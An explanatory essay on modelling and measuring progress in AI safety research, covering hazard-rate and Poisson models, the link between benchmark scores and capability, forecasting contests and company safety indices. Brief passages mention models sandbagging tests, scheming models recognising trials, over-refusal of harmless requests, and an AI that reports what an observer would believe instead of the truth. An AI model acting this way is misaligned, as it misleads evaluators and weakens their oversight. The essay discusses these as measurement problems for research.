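# Modelling progress in AI safety research under limited time and resources

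## The simplest model of research against a deadline

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a system), and testing. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. The two compete for people and for computing power, or compute, because chips that a laboratory is using for one are unavailable for the other and for serving customers.

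Unlike most science, safety research has a deadline. A method for catching a dangerous tendency in a system is useful before the system goes into operation, but worthless after an irreversible accident. People who plan or fund the research therefore want to know how fast it is progressing, and they have built small mathematical models that relate progress to the quality of methods, the speed at which researchers can test ideas, the time left, and the people, money and compute devoted to the research. The simplest model uses three numbers, and much of the other work on the subject is about where that model fails.

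### Why there is a deadline

The deadline is usually the arrival of some specified level of AI, and capability research determines when that happens. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. *question 5 the timeline hyperparameter*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AGI to the day on which safety researchers must "turn in their work", finished or not. The reasoning is that an AGI nobody knows how to control is unlikely to be benign by luck, so the control problem needs solving first.

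Faster capability research brings the deadline closer and also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of AI systems before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development runs twice as fast, each generation is replaced twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. Competition also draws people and AI labour towards capabilities, so a race can reduce both the safety effort and the time available for it.

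The closest published model of this situation is in Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 paper, *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. It has two thresholds, an amount of research sufficient to build an AGI and a probably larger amount sufficient to build one with values that people would favour ("friendly AI", or FAI). The outcome depends on which threshold is reached first. Safety research can also leak, meaning that a safety paper may teach its readers something about building AGI. Suppose 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capability research remain. A project then has to produce at least ten units of safety research for each unit of capability research to avoid leaving safety research further behind. By that standard, their hypothetical mathematics paper, with a ratio of 11, helps, while their hypothetical rat-brain simulation, with a ratio of 6, does harm despite the safety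 research it produces.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the outcome is all-or-nothing. One commenter on the post called this the most controversial assumption and hoped it was false. If people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops, a contest between two thresholds is the wrong model.

### Stock, flow and hazard

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, like a bank balance. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, like monthly deposits. Safety knowledge, the usable methods and findings that safety research has produced so far, is a stock, and research is the flow into it. Research productivity is the amount of safety knowledge that a given amount of effort adds. The stock can also have an outflow, when experienced people leave or a method stops working on newer systems.

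Knowledge has no natural unit, so Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures it by the danger it removes, which requires a hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard of a catastrophe is 0.01 a month for a year, the hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

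Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to the stock of safety knowledge on Gan's scale halves every later hazard. The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) defines safety productivity as the amount of knowledge, on the same scale, that a month of safety work adds at a reference share of compute and a given level of capability.

Meeting the deadline then means accumulating enough safety knowledge in time, which in Gan's worked scenario is 4.05, a 57-fold cut in hazard, before AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. If every chip is used for safety research, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months the scenario allows. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as this, no policy could meet the requirement. These figures follow from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and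 from Gan's modelling choices. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

### Three numbers

Research often progresses less smoothly than the stock in Gan's model. A group can try things for months with nothing to show and then find something that works, so a model of this process needs to include chance. The model below is an illustration based on textbook probability, and nobody has fitted it to data on safety research.

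A group needs certain results, such as a training method that holds up under pressure or a way to detect a particular kind of deception. It runs v tests a month, and each test has a chance q of yielding a result it needs. The deadline is T months away. The chance q roughly represents the quality of the group's methods and its research taste, which is its skill at choosing what to try.

The group runs vT tests before the deadline, and the expected number of results is qvT. The chance that one test fails is 1 − q, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q) multiplied by itself vT times. For small q this is very close to exp(−qvT), which makes the chance of at least one result

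1 − exp(−qvT).

This is the same formula as the one for catastrophes, with a research result in place of a disaster. The hazard rate of a result is qv a month, which adds up to qvT over T months. If the group needs several results, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of getting exactly k of them as exp(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is qvT and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

A group that runs five tests a month for two years runs 120 tests. If each test has a 2 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes is 2.4. The table shows how the group's chances change with these numbers.

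| Case | q | v | T (months) | Expected results | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.02 | 5 | 24 | 2.4 | 91% | 43% |
| Half the time | 0.02 | 5 | 12 | 1.2 | 70% | 12% |
| Half the time, twice the tests | 0.02 | 10 | 12 | 2.4 | 91% | 43% |
| Half the time, tests twice as good | 0.04 | 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 91% | 43% |
| Twice the time | 0.02 | 5 | 48 | 4.8 | 99% | 86% |

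If a group that needs one result loses a year, it loses about a quarter of its chance of success, while a group that needs three loses almost three quarters. In either case, doubling the number of tests or the quality of each test fully offsets the loss, because the formula depends only on the product of the three numbers.

How much a further month adds to the chance of success depends on how many results the group needs. If it needs only one, returns diminish from the start, with the first month adding almost ten percentage points and the twenty-fifth less than one. *Market Structure and Schumpeterian Growth*, a paper in growth economics, finds the same pattern for firms, where even constant returns in research imply that each further unit of input adds less to the chance of an innovation. If the group needs three results, the first month adds almost nothing, and the monthly gain rises to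 about 2.7 points around month 20 before falling. It is therefore not safe to assume diminishing returns for a programme that still needs several results, at least early on.

### Where the numbers stop being interchangeable

Economists have used the same kind of model for decades to study firms racing for a patent. In the models that Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum published around 1980, a firm's hazard rate of discovery depends only on its current spending. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls such races memoryless. A firm that has worked on the problem for ten years is no more likely to solve it next month than a newcomer with the same budget. The formula above is also memoryless. More generally, time, speed and quality are interchangeable only under five assumptions.

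1. Tests can reveal what matters. This may fail because AI models can alter their behaviour according to the context they are in, a difficulty for safety testing that AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions.
2. Tests are independent of one another. This may fail because tests that rest on the same method share its flaws.
3. No step waits for another. This may fail because some advances have to come in order, which is what a commenter objected to in the model by Gooen and Shovelain.
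4. The chance q stays constant. This may fail because researchers learn as they go, and also because they tend to use up the easy ideas first.
5. The group knows the deadline. This may fail because nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, the uncertainty from which Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for doing work early.

The second and fourth assumptions do more work than they seem to, and it is easy to put numbers on them.

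The model assumes that tests succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all 120 tests rest on one method, which has an even chance of being worthless. If the method is sound, each test succeeds 4 percent of the time, so the average success rate is still 2 percent and the expected number of results is still 2.4. But the chance of at least one result drops from 91 percent to 50. The chance of at least three stays near 43 percent, but doubling the time or the number of tests now raises it only to 50 percent, compared with 86 percent in the table, because more testing doesn't help if the method is worthless. Raising it further requires a different method, so q is no longer interchangeable with time and the number of tests.

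If q rises as researchers learn from their failures, doubling the rate of testing no longer makes up for halving the time. In Doraszelski's model, the hazard rate of a discovery has two parts, one proportional to current effort and one that grows with the stock of knowledge from past effort. Over a whole project, the first part's total is proportional to effort multiplied by time, as before. In the simplest case, the second part's total is proportional to effort multiplied by the square of time, because knowledge accumulates. Suppose each part accounts for half of the 2.4 expected results in the starting case. With half the time and twice the rate of testing, the first part still contributes 1.2 results, but the second contributes only 0.6. The expected number falls to 1.8, and the chance of at least three results falls from 43 percent to 27 percent.

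It may also be that q is constant but unknown, which is surely the normal case. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* deals with this case for a different question, when AGI will arrive. He treats research as a series of trials with a fixed, unknown chance of success. If the estimated chance of success on the first trial is 1 in m, then after N failures the estimate for the next trial is 1/(N + m), because each failure is some evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. In our example, m = 50 matches the 2 percent chance per test. Before any work starts, the chance of at least one result in 120 tests is then 71 percent, compared with 91 percent for a group that knows its q. After a year and 60 failures, the estimated chance per test has fallen to 0.9 percent. The group's chance of finding anything in its second year is about 36 percent, while the simple formula still gives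 70 percent.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* reaches a similar rule by a different argument. When researchers don't know how hard a problem is, even to within an order of magnitude, each doubling of the total resources spent on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it. A second year of work then adds about as much chance of success as the third and fourth together. This is a reason to expect less from extra effort late in a long, unsuccessful programme than qvT suggests.

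Davidson says that a constant chance of success per trial is "of course unrealistic", but he defends the assumption. He compared his framework with one in which several steps must be completed in sequence, and after a few decades of failure the two agreed, within a factor of two, about the chance of success on the next trial. He thinks the answer depends far more on the inputs than on the form of the model. That seems reasonable for AGI timelines, though he doesn't claim the argument is conclusive. It applies poorly to safety research against a near deadline. The two models agree because the sequential one is agnostic about how many steps remain, so there could be only one left. A safety group with two years to go doesn't have the decades over which the models come to agree, and it may know that two particular steps are still missing.

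## What counts as progress and how it can be measured

A safety group can know that two steps are missing only if it can recognise a finished step. The formula 1 − exp(−qvT) takes that for granted, because it counts the results a group needs without asking how anyone would identify them. In practice, people who talk about progress in safety research may mean any of four things:

- Effort: the people, money and compute that go into the research.
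- Outputs: the papers, datasets and software tools that come out of it.
- Scores: how well AI systems do on safety tests.
- Risk reduction: how far the research lowers the chance of serious harm.

Risk reduction is the goal of AI safety research, and Gan's scale of safety knowledge represents it. It is much harder to observe than effort, outputs or scores, so people usually report those and hope that risk falls as they rise.

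Effort, outputs and test scores can all rise without reducing the total hazard from a company's models. Suppose a company doubles its truthfulness team from ten people to twenty, and the team publishes eight papers a year instead of four. The company's next model scores 60 percent instead of 45 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The old model carried a hazard of 0.002 a month of serious harm from false answers, and another 0.002 from people using it to build weapons. The new model is more truthful, which halves the hazard from false answers to 0.001. But it is also larger and contains more information about pathogens, which raises the weapons hazard to 0.003. The total hazard is still 0.004 a month.

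The numbers in this example are invented, but real models do show both tendencies.

### How far safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the apparent progress on safety benchmarks was simply models becoming more capable. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of a model's results. To calculate that number, they put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, and they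 used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, scoring the safety benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. Spearman correlation depends only on how two measures rank the models. It is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

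| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
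| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching stated confidence to actual accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that unlocks harmful answers | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
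| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. The amount of compute used in training predicted many of the scores about as well as capability did, with a correlation of 83.1 percent for TruthfulQA. A company can therefore raise such a score by training a bigger model and present the gain as safety work, which they call safetywashing. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias with two versions. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a model that guesses may reveal a stereotype. In the other version, the passage contains the answer, so it mostly tests reading, and its correlation with capability is 76.8 percent. BBQ included this version only as a contrast to the ambiguous one, but Ren and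 colleagues found Google DeepMind reporting it as a safety metric.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of test. Researchers often measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with the Brier score, where lower is better. This score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "refinement" term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks far better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for the calibration error alone.

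A property can still be important when the correlation is high. If truthfulness does improve with scale, that is good news, and Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should move on to problems that scale won't fix. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

The negative correlations matter more for measuring research. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a team that keeps it constant from one generation to the next may have achieved a lot even though the score hasn't changed. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, so a team's score could improve even if its research contributed nothing. In both cases, the relevant measure is the difference between the score and what it would have been without the research. Correlations across models from different developers can't provide that measure, because they don't show how applying a safety method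 changes a given model.

### What audits in 2026 add

Safety tests meant to measure the same property often rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how tests of the same property ranked them. The rankings mostly agreed for reasoning and knowledge, but for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. A company could therefore honestly report progress on bias using one test while another test of bias showed its models getting worse.

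The paper doesn't conclude that the tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. That is fair, but the scores still don't work as a measure of progress, because someone still has to decide which of those things matters.

Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were also more likely to agree if both used a language model as the judge. This predicted agreement much better than whether they tested the same property. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed better with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ item, the passage mentions only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle it. A model may answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias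 result in recent commercial releases.

Caution can also be mistaken for safety. In the same data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example from tests of agents, AI systems that act by using software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7 percent of the records are. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 percent of its alarms are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

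A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. An agent that tries and fails gets the same AgentHarm score as one that refuses, so some of the model's apparent safety may be due to weakness that the next generation will not have.

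Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that such comparisons can easily mislead. With seven models, there looked to be a trade-off between AgentHarm and the share of harmless records that a model clears on R-Judge, but the correlation went from −64 percent to 2 percent when they used 18 models. This is a reason to treat Ren and colleagues' figures, which rest on 26 chat models, as approximate too.

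Safety research may still have a measurable effect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agents, finds that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It also reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from general scaling. This result is closer to evidence about research than a rising score is, because it includes an estimate of the effect of scaling alone.

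### Forecasts of capability and robustness

Despite their faults, benchmarks let people commit to a forecast and find out whether they were right. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best performance that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three benchmarks tested capability, and the fourth tested adversarial robustness, the ability to give the right answer when someone has altered the input to cause a mistake. The robustness benchmark used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with changes too slight for a person to notice.

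| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, as a sign that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. But the shortfall was only 3.8 points and within the range the forecasters considered plausible, so the main surprise was how fast capabilities had grown. His second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), reported 69.6 percent on MATH by June 2023, but it scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts.

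Robustness has improved only a little since then. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this type of test, stood at 73.7 percent, about seven points above the 2022 result. It came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calls the problem "long-studied, yet still unsolved" and notes that the best accuracy on unaltered pictures is about 100 percent. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) got only 82 to 94 percent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right.

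One test of small image classifiers can't establish the pace of all safety research. Slow progress could mean that the problem is hard or that few people are working on it, and the contest can't distinguish the two because it tracked scores but not effort. Still, the result is consistent with a finding from Ren and colleagues that, among vision models trained to resist attack, robustness on a larger image set had a correlation of −41.8 percent with ordinary accuracy. Robustness seems to be a safety property that doesn't automatically improve as models get better in general, which makes it a better indicator of safety research than TruthfulQA, though a narrow one.

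### Tracking safety over time

The best-known attempt to grade AI safety at regular intervals is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses companies and is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. A panel of AI experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. An A is worth 4.0 and an F zero. Anthropic came first in July 2026 with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety.

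In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the same three companies scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08, so the leaders' scores hardly changed in seven months. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Part of the change may come from the index itself, which went from seven indicators of current harms to nine. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences, since OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points.

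These grades mainly measure companies' conduct. The July edition found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs. A laboratory could invent a much better way to detect deception with little change in its grade.

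The British government's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and publishes the results as aggregated trends. Having one outside tester follow successive models avoids some of the problems of comparing figures that companies choose and produce themselves. But the trends concern AI progress in fields such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Greater capabilities in these fields show how much more safety methods will have to handle, but don't by themselves show whether those methods are improving.

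Coverage of other areas is incomplete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the whole field, finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks of responsible AI. For fairness, privacy and explainability, the standardised data needed to track progress doesn't exist. The survey also finds that improving one property can worsen another, for instance when gains in privacy reduce fairness, so anyone building an overall index has to decide how much each property counts. Reports of AI incidents are increasing. These reports at least reflect actual harms or near misses, but their number also grows as more people use AI and as reporting becomes more common, so it can rise even if each system is becoming safer.

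### Measuring research by the risk it removes

The measurement that Gan found missing is hard to make because the catastrophe in question hasn't happened. Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazard is below 0.01 a month would take about 300 months without a catastrophe, because exp(−0.01 × 300) is 0.05. AI systems would have to stay much the same for those 25 years. Showing that a research programme had halved the hazard would take even longer.

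Researchers therefore have to measure progress using events that are common enough to count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues for borrowing from risk management, with metrics that express probabilities. For a single route to harm, the hazard is roughly the number of times a month the harm could occur, multiplied by the chance that the system does the dangerous thing and by the chance that nothing else prevents the harm. Researchers can measure the system's chance of doing the dangerous thing by testing the same model with and without a new method.

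In a hypothetical case, a model does something dangerous in 20 of 10,000 trials without the method and in 10 with it. The method has halved the hazard from this route, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69, on Gan's scale. If it took twelve researcher-months to develop, the productivity is 0.058 per researcher-month.

This figure is highly uncertain, for two reasons. The first is that the counts are as low as 20 and 10, so the 95 percent interval for the 0.69 runs from −0.07 to 1.45, and the method may have done nothing. Ten times as many trials, with 200 and 100 dangerous actions, would narrow the interval to between 0.45 and 0.93, and would require only more money. The second and larger problem is that experiments on one route can't establish how much of the total danger it accounts for, so for now that share has to come from judgement. If the share is a tenth, halving the danger from this route lowers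 the total hazard by 5 percent, which is worth 0.051 on Gan's scale, or 0.004 per researcher-month, less than a tenth of the original figure.

The trials must also resemble real use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to cause harm, which is closer to actual misuse than a model's answers to a fixed list of questions. The paper also warns that models can deliberately underperform in tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post whose graphs are illustrations rather than data, makes a similar point about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Models already know a good deal about their situation, so if they became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. In the example, the fall from 20 dangerous actions to 10 might then mean only that the model had got better at recognising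 a trial.

Effort is easier to count than risk, but counting only successful projects overstates the field's productivity. The twelve researcher-months were spent on a project that worked. If nine similar projects produced nothing, the field spent 120 researcher-months on the same gain, and its productivity is a tenth of what the successful team would report. Researcher-months also differ in value, so some funders weight them by ability and relevance to get quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which requires another judgement. Gan's monthly figure rests on forecasters' judgements and involves no such accounting.

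Finally, the stock of safety knowledge in Gan's model lowers every later hazard, whereas an experiment measures only a method's effect on the AI model tested. To find out how much of the 0.69 remains, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on each new generation of AI models, with attackers free to adapt.

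## The quality of research methods

A method's effect may not carry over to later AI models, so an estimate of its quality should count only progress that still matters at the deadline. Method quality is therefore the expected progress per test on the problem that matters, averaged over the tests researchers run with the method. In the formula 1 − exp(−qvT), method quality is the main influence on q, the chance that a test yields a needed result.

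### Relevance, information and execution

Expected progress per test is the product of three factors:

method quality = r × i × e

The first quantity, r, is the chance that the line of work is relevant to the real problem. The second, i, is how much researchers learn about their question from a well-run test. The third, e, is the fraction of that information that remains after mistakes in running the test.

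Suppose a group wants to know whether a training method removes a hidden aim from a model or only teaches the model to conceal it. The group plants an aim in a small model, trains the model to drop it, and looks for traces of the aim. Here r is the chance that planted aims behave like those that might arise naturally in much larger models. The group can measure i, the information a test yields, in bits. A test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit, but if the group was 95 percent sure of the outcome beforehand, the test yields only 0.29 bits on average.

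Execution matters more than one might expect. If bugs and small samples make a one-bit test give the wrong answer one time in five, it yields 0.28 bits, so e is 0.28. With r at 0.3, method quality is 0.3 × 1 × 0.28, or about 0.08 relevant bits per test. Cutting the errors to one in twenty would raise that to 0.21, as much as the group would gain by raising r from 0.3 to 0.77. (Bits aren't all worth the same, of course. Learning that a method works at all is worth more than learning its best setting.)

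People easily confuse the quality of research methods with speed, which is a separate number, v in the formula. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken much longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project. In METR's survey of AI use, participants estimated that the value of their work changed by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR expects changes in speed to typically be larger than changes in value.

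Talent also differs from method quality because it stays with researchers when they change methods. Good researchers tend to choose good methods, so we can't separate the two by looking at a laboratory's record. They overlap in research taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 LessWrong post, divides this into strategic taste (picking the problem) and tactical taste (designing experiments that tell hypotheses apart and interpreting ambiguous results). Strategic taste mostly affects r, and tactical taste mostly affects i.

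### Doing the likely failures first

Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group set up the forecasting contest on robustness, treats research as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Each step takes time and yields information, and a project often succeeds only if several parts do. Many people begin with the easy parts, as he used to. If the hard part then fails, the plan no longer makes sense and most of the easy work is wasted. Steinhardt's rule is to start with the parts that remove the most uncertainty per unit of time.

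Suppose a group wants to build a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. The group needs a large set of labelled conversations, which takes eight weeks to build and has a 95 percent chance of success. It also needs a detector trained on one kind of lie to recognise other kinds, which it can test on a small sample in two weeks, with a 40 percent chance of success.

- If the group builds the dataset first, the project takes 8 + 0.95 × 2 = 9.9 weeks on average.
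- If it runs the check first, the project takes 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 weeks.

Doing the check before the dataset saves 4.7 weeks on average, and the project has a 38 percent chance of success either way. In general, if a part takes time t and succeeds with probability p, the group should start with the part that has the highest (1 − p)/t, its chance of failure per week. This value is 0.3 for the check and about 0.006 for the dataset. The group doesn't need precise estimates, because the check should come first unless its chance of success is above 98.75 percent.

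This calculation assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a part. Steinhardt also considers failures that can show at any moment, with a constant hazard of −ln(p)/t. The two versions sometimes give different orders. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If failures show only at the end, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average and doing the hard one first saves 18. With a constant hazard, doing the hard task first is slightly better. He recommends the hazard version for longer lists, because trying every possible order quickly becomes impractical. But sorting by (1 − p)/t also works for longer lists, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always shortens the expected time.

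Whether this is an improvement in quality or in speed depends on what counts as a test. If a test is a whole project, the gain is in speed, because each project's chance of success stays at 38 percent and the group gets through almost twice as many. If a test is a week of work, the gain is in quality, because the group learns more in an average week. Anyone comparing methods has to use one unit throughout, or they will count the same gain twice.

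Steinhardt thinks that doing tasks in a good order is enough to make research two to three times as efficient, and that quick early checks on every part increase efficiency further. He reports going from little progress in over a year to finishing one project every four months. This is one person's experience, and he says other changes contributed to the improvement.

He also warns that a failed experiment may teach very little. If a plan has three interdependent steps and ten ways to do each, it has 1,000 versions. One failure eliminates only one version, but an explanation of why that version failed may eliminate hundreds.

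### Looking for failures on paper

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, looks for ways an algorithm could fail before running any experiment. In 2021 he described his work as alternating between two steps: proposing an algorithm for training an AI system to do what people want, and trying to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that works against them. If he finds one, he looks for an algorithm that handles that case and starts again. He wants an algorithm for which he can't find any such story, even an unlikely one.

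Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this procedure in a 2021 report on getting a model to reveal what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A natural proposal is to train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people can check the answers. But the AI might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. It would then pass every check in training, but if a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, it would answer that the diamond was safe. Penalising complicated strategies might fix this if honesty is simpler, but it fails whenever predicting the person is simpler.

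The best argument for worst-case analysis is that the AI systems people worry about most don't exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. A counterexample can rule out a whole family of algorithms in an afternoon. If an algorithm works even in the worst case, researchers don't have to guess which kind of AI will be built.

The procedure relies on somebody thinking of the failure, so an algorithm may survive only because nobody imagined the right case. The standard is also very strict, so the procedure can reject algorithms that would have worked well enough in practice.

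Empirical work on current models has the opposite strengths. Real models behave in ways nobody predicted, so experiments reveal failures and successes that nobody would have thought of. Experiments can also measure how often a failure occurs, such as 20 times in 10,000 trials, whereas a counterexample shows only that it is possible. A developer needs to know these rates when choosing between two imperfect methods. However, r may be low, because today's models may differ from later ones in the way that matters.

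The balance between experiments and arguments depends on the deadline. If it is two years away, the models that matter will probably have a lot in common with today's, which raises r for experiments. If it is twenty years away, an argument that doesn't depend on the details of current models should last better. Researchers can also combine the two. They could use the diamond story to decide what to look for, then train small models in a similar setting and count how many learn to predict the observer.

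### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The most explicit attempt to put numbers on research taste is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. (In January 2026 the group corrected some of its published forecasts, which made progress slightly slower.) The model is about capability research, and in particular about finding better algorithms. Its main equation for research is

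research effort = T × X

where T is research taste and X is experiment throughput, roughly the rate at which a project gets experiments done. Taste is the value of the experiments that a researcher selects, relative to those of a median researcher at the company, whose taste is 1. It covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Throughput depends on coding labour L and the compute C available for experiments:

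X = (α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The central estimate of ρ is −0.155, so a surplus of coders only partly makes up for a shortage of compute, and vice versa. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 produce diminishing returns, so doubling compute and coders together raises throughput by between 41 and 57 percent. Doubling taste doubles research effort.

Research effort then raises software efficiency S, the capability developers get from a given amount of compute. S increases at a rate of S^(1 − β) × T × X, where β represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the project needs 2^β times the research effort to maintain the same percentage growth.

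In the model, human researchers' taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.70 times the median taste, or a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation. To get the same gain from throughput, a project of median researchers would need between 7 and 14 times the coders and compute.

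The evidence for 3.70 is not very good. The forecasters say that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Their survey had 12 responses, and they advise treating it with great caution. If taste is lognormal, the factor per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. In the survey, the ratio between these two factors was 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. This fits a lognormal shape but can't confirm the size of the spread.

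In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the model's predecessor, Kokotajlo and Lifland separated selecting experiments from implementing them. They guessed that an AI that speeds up coding about 100-fold would speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because somebody still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. They estimated a 25-fold speedup for an AI that also does the rest of the job as well as the best human researchers. Research taste accounts for only part of the difference, since the second AI does all research tasks much faster than people do.

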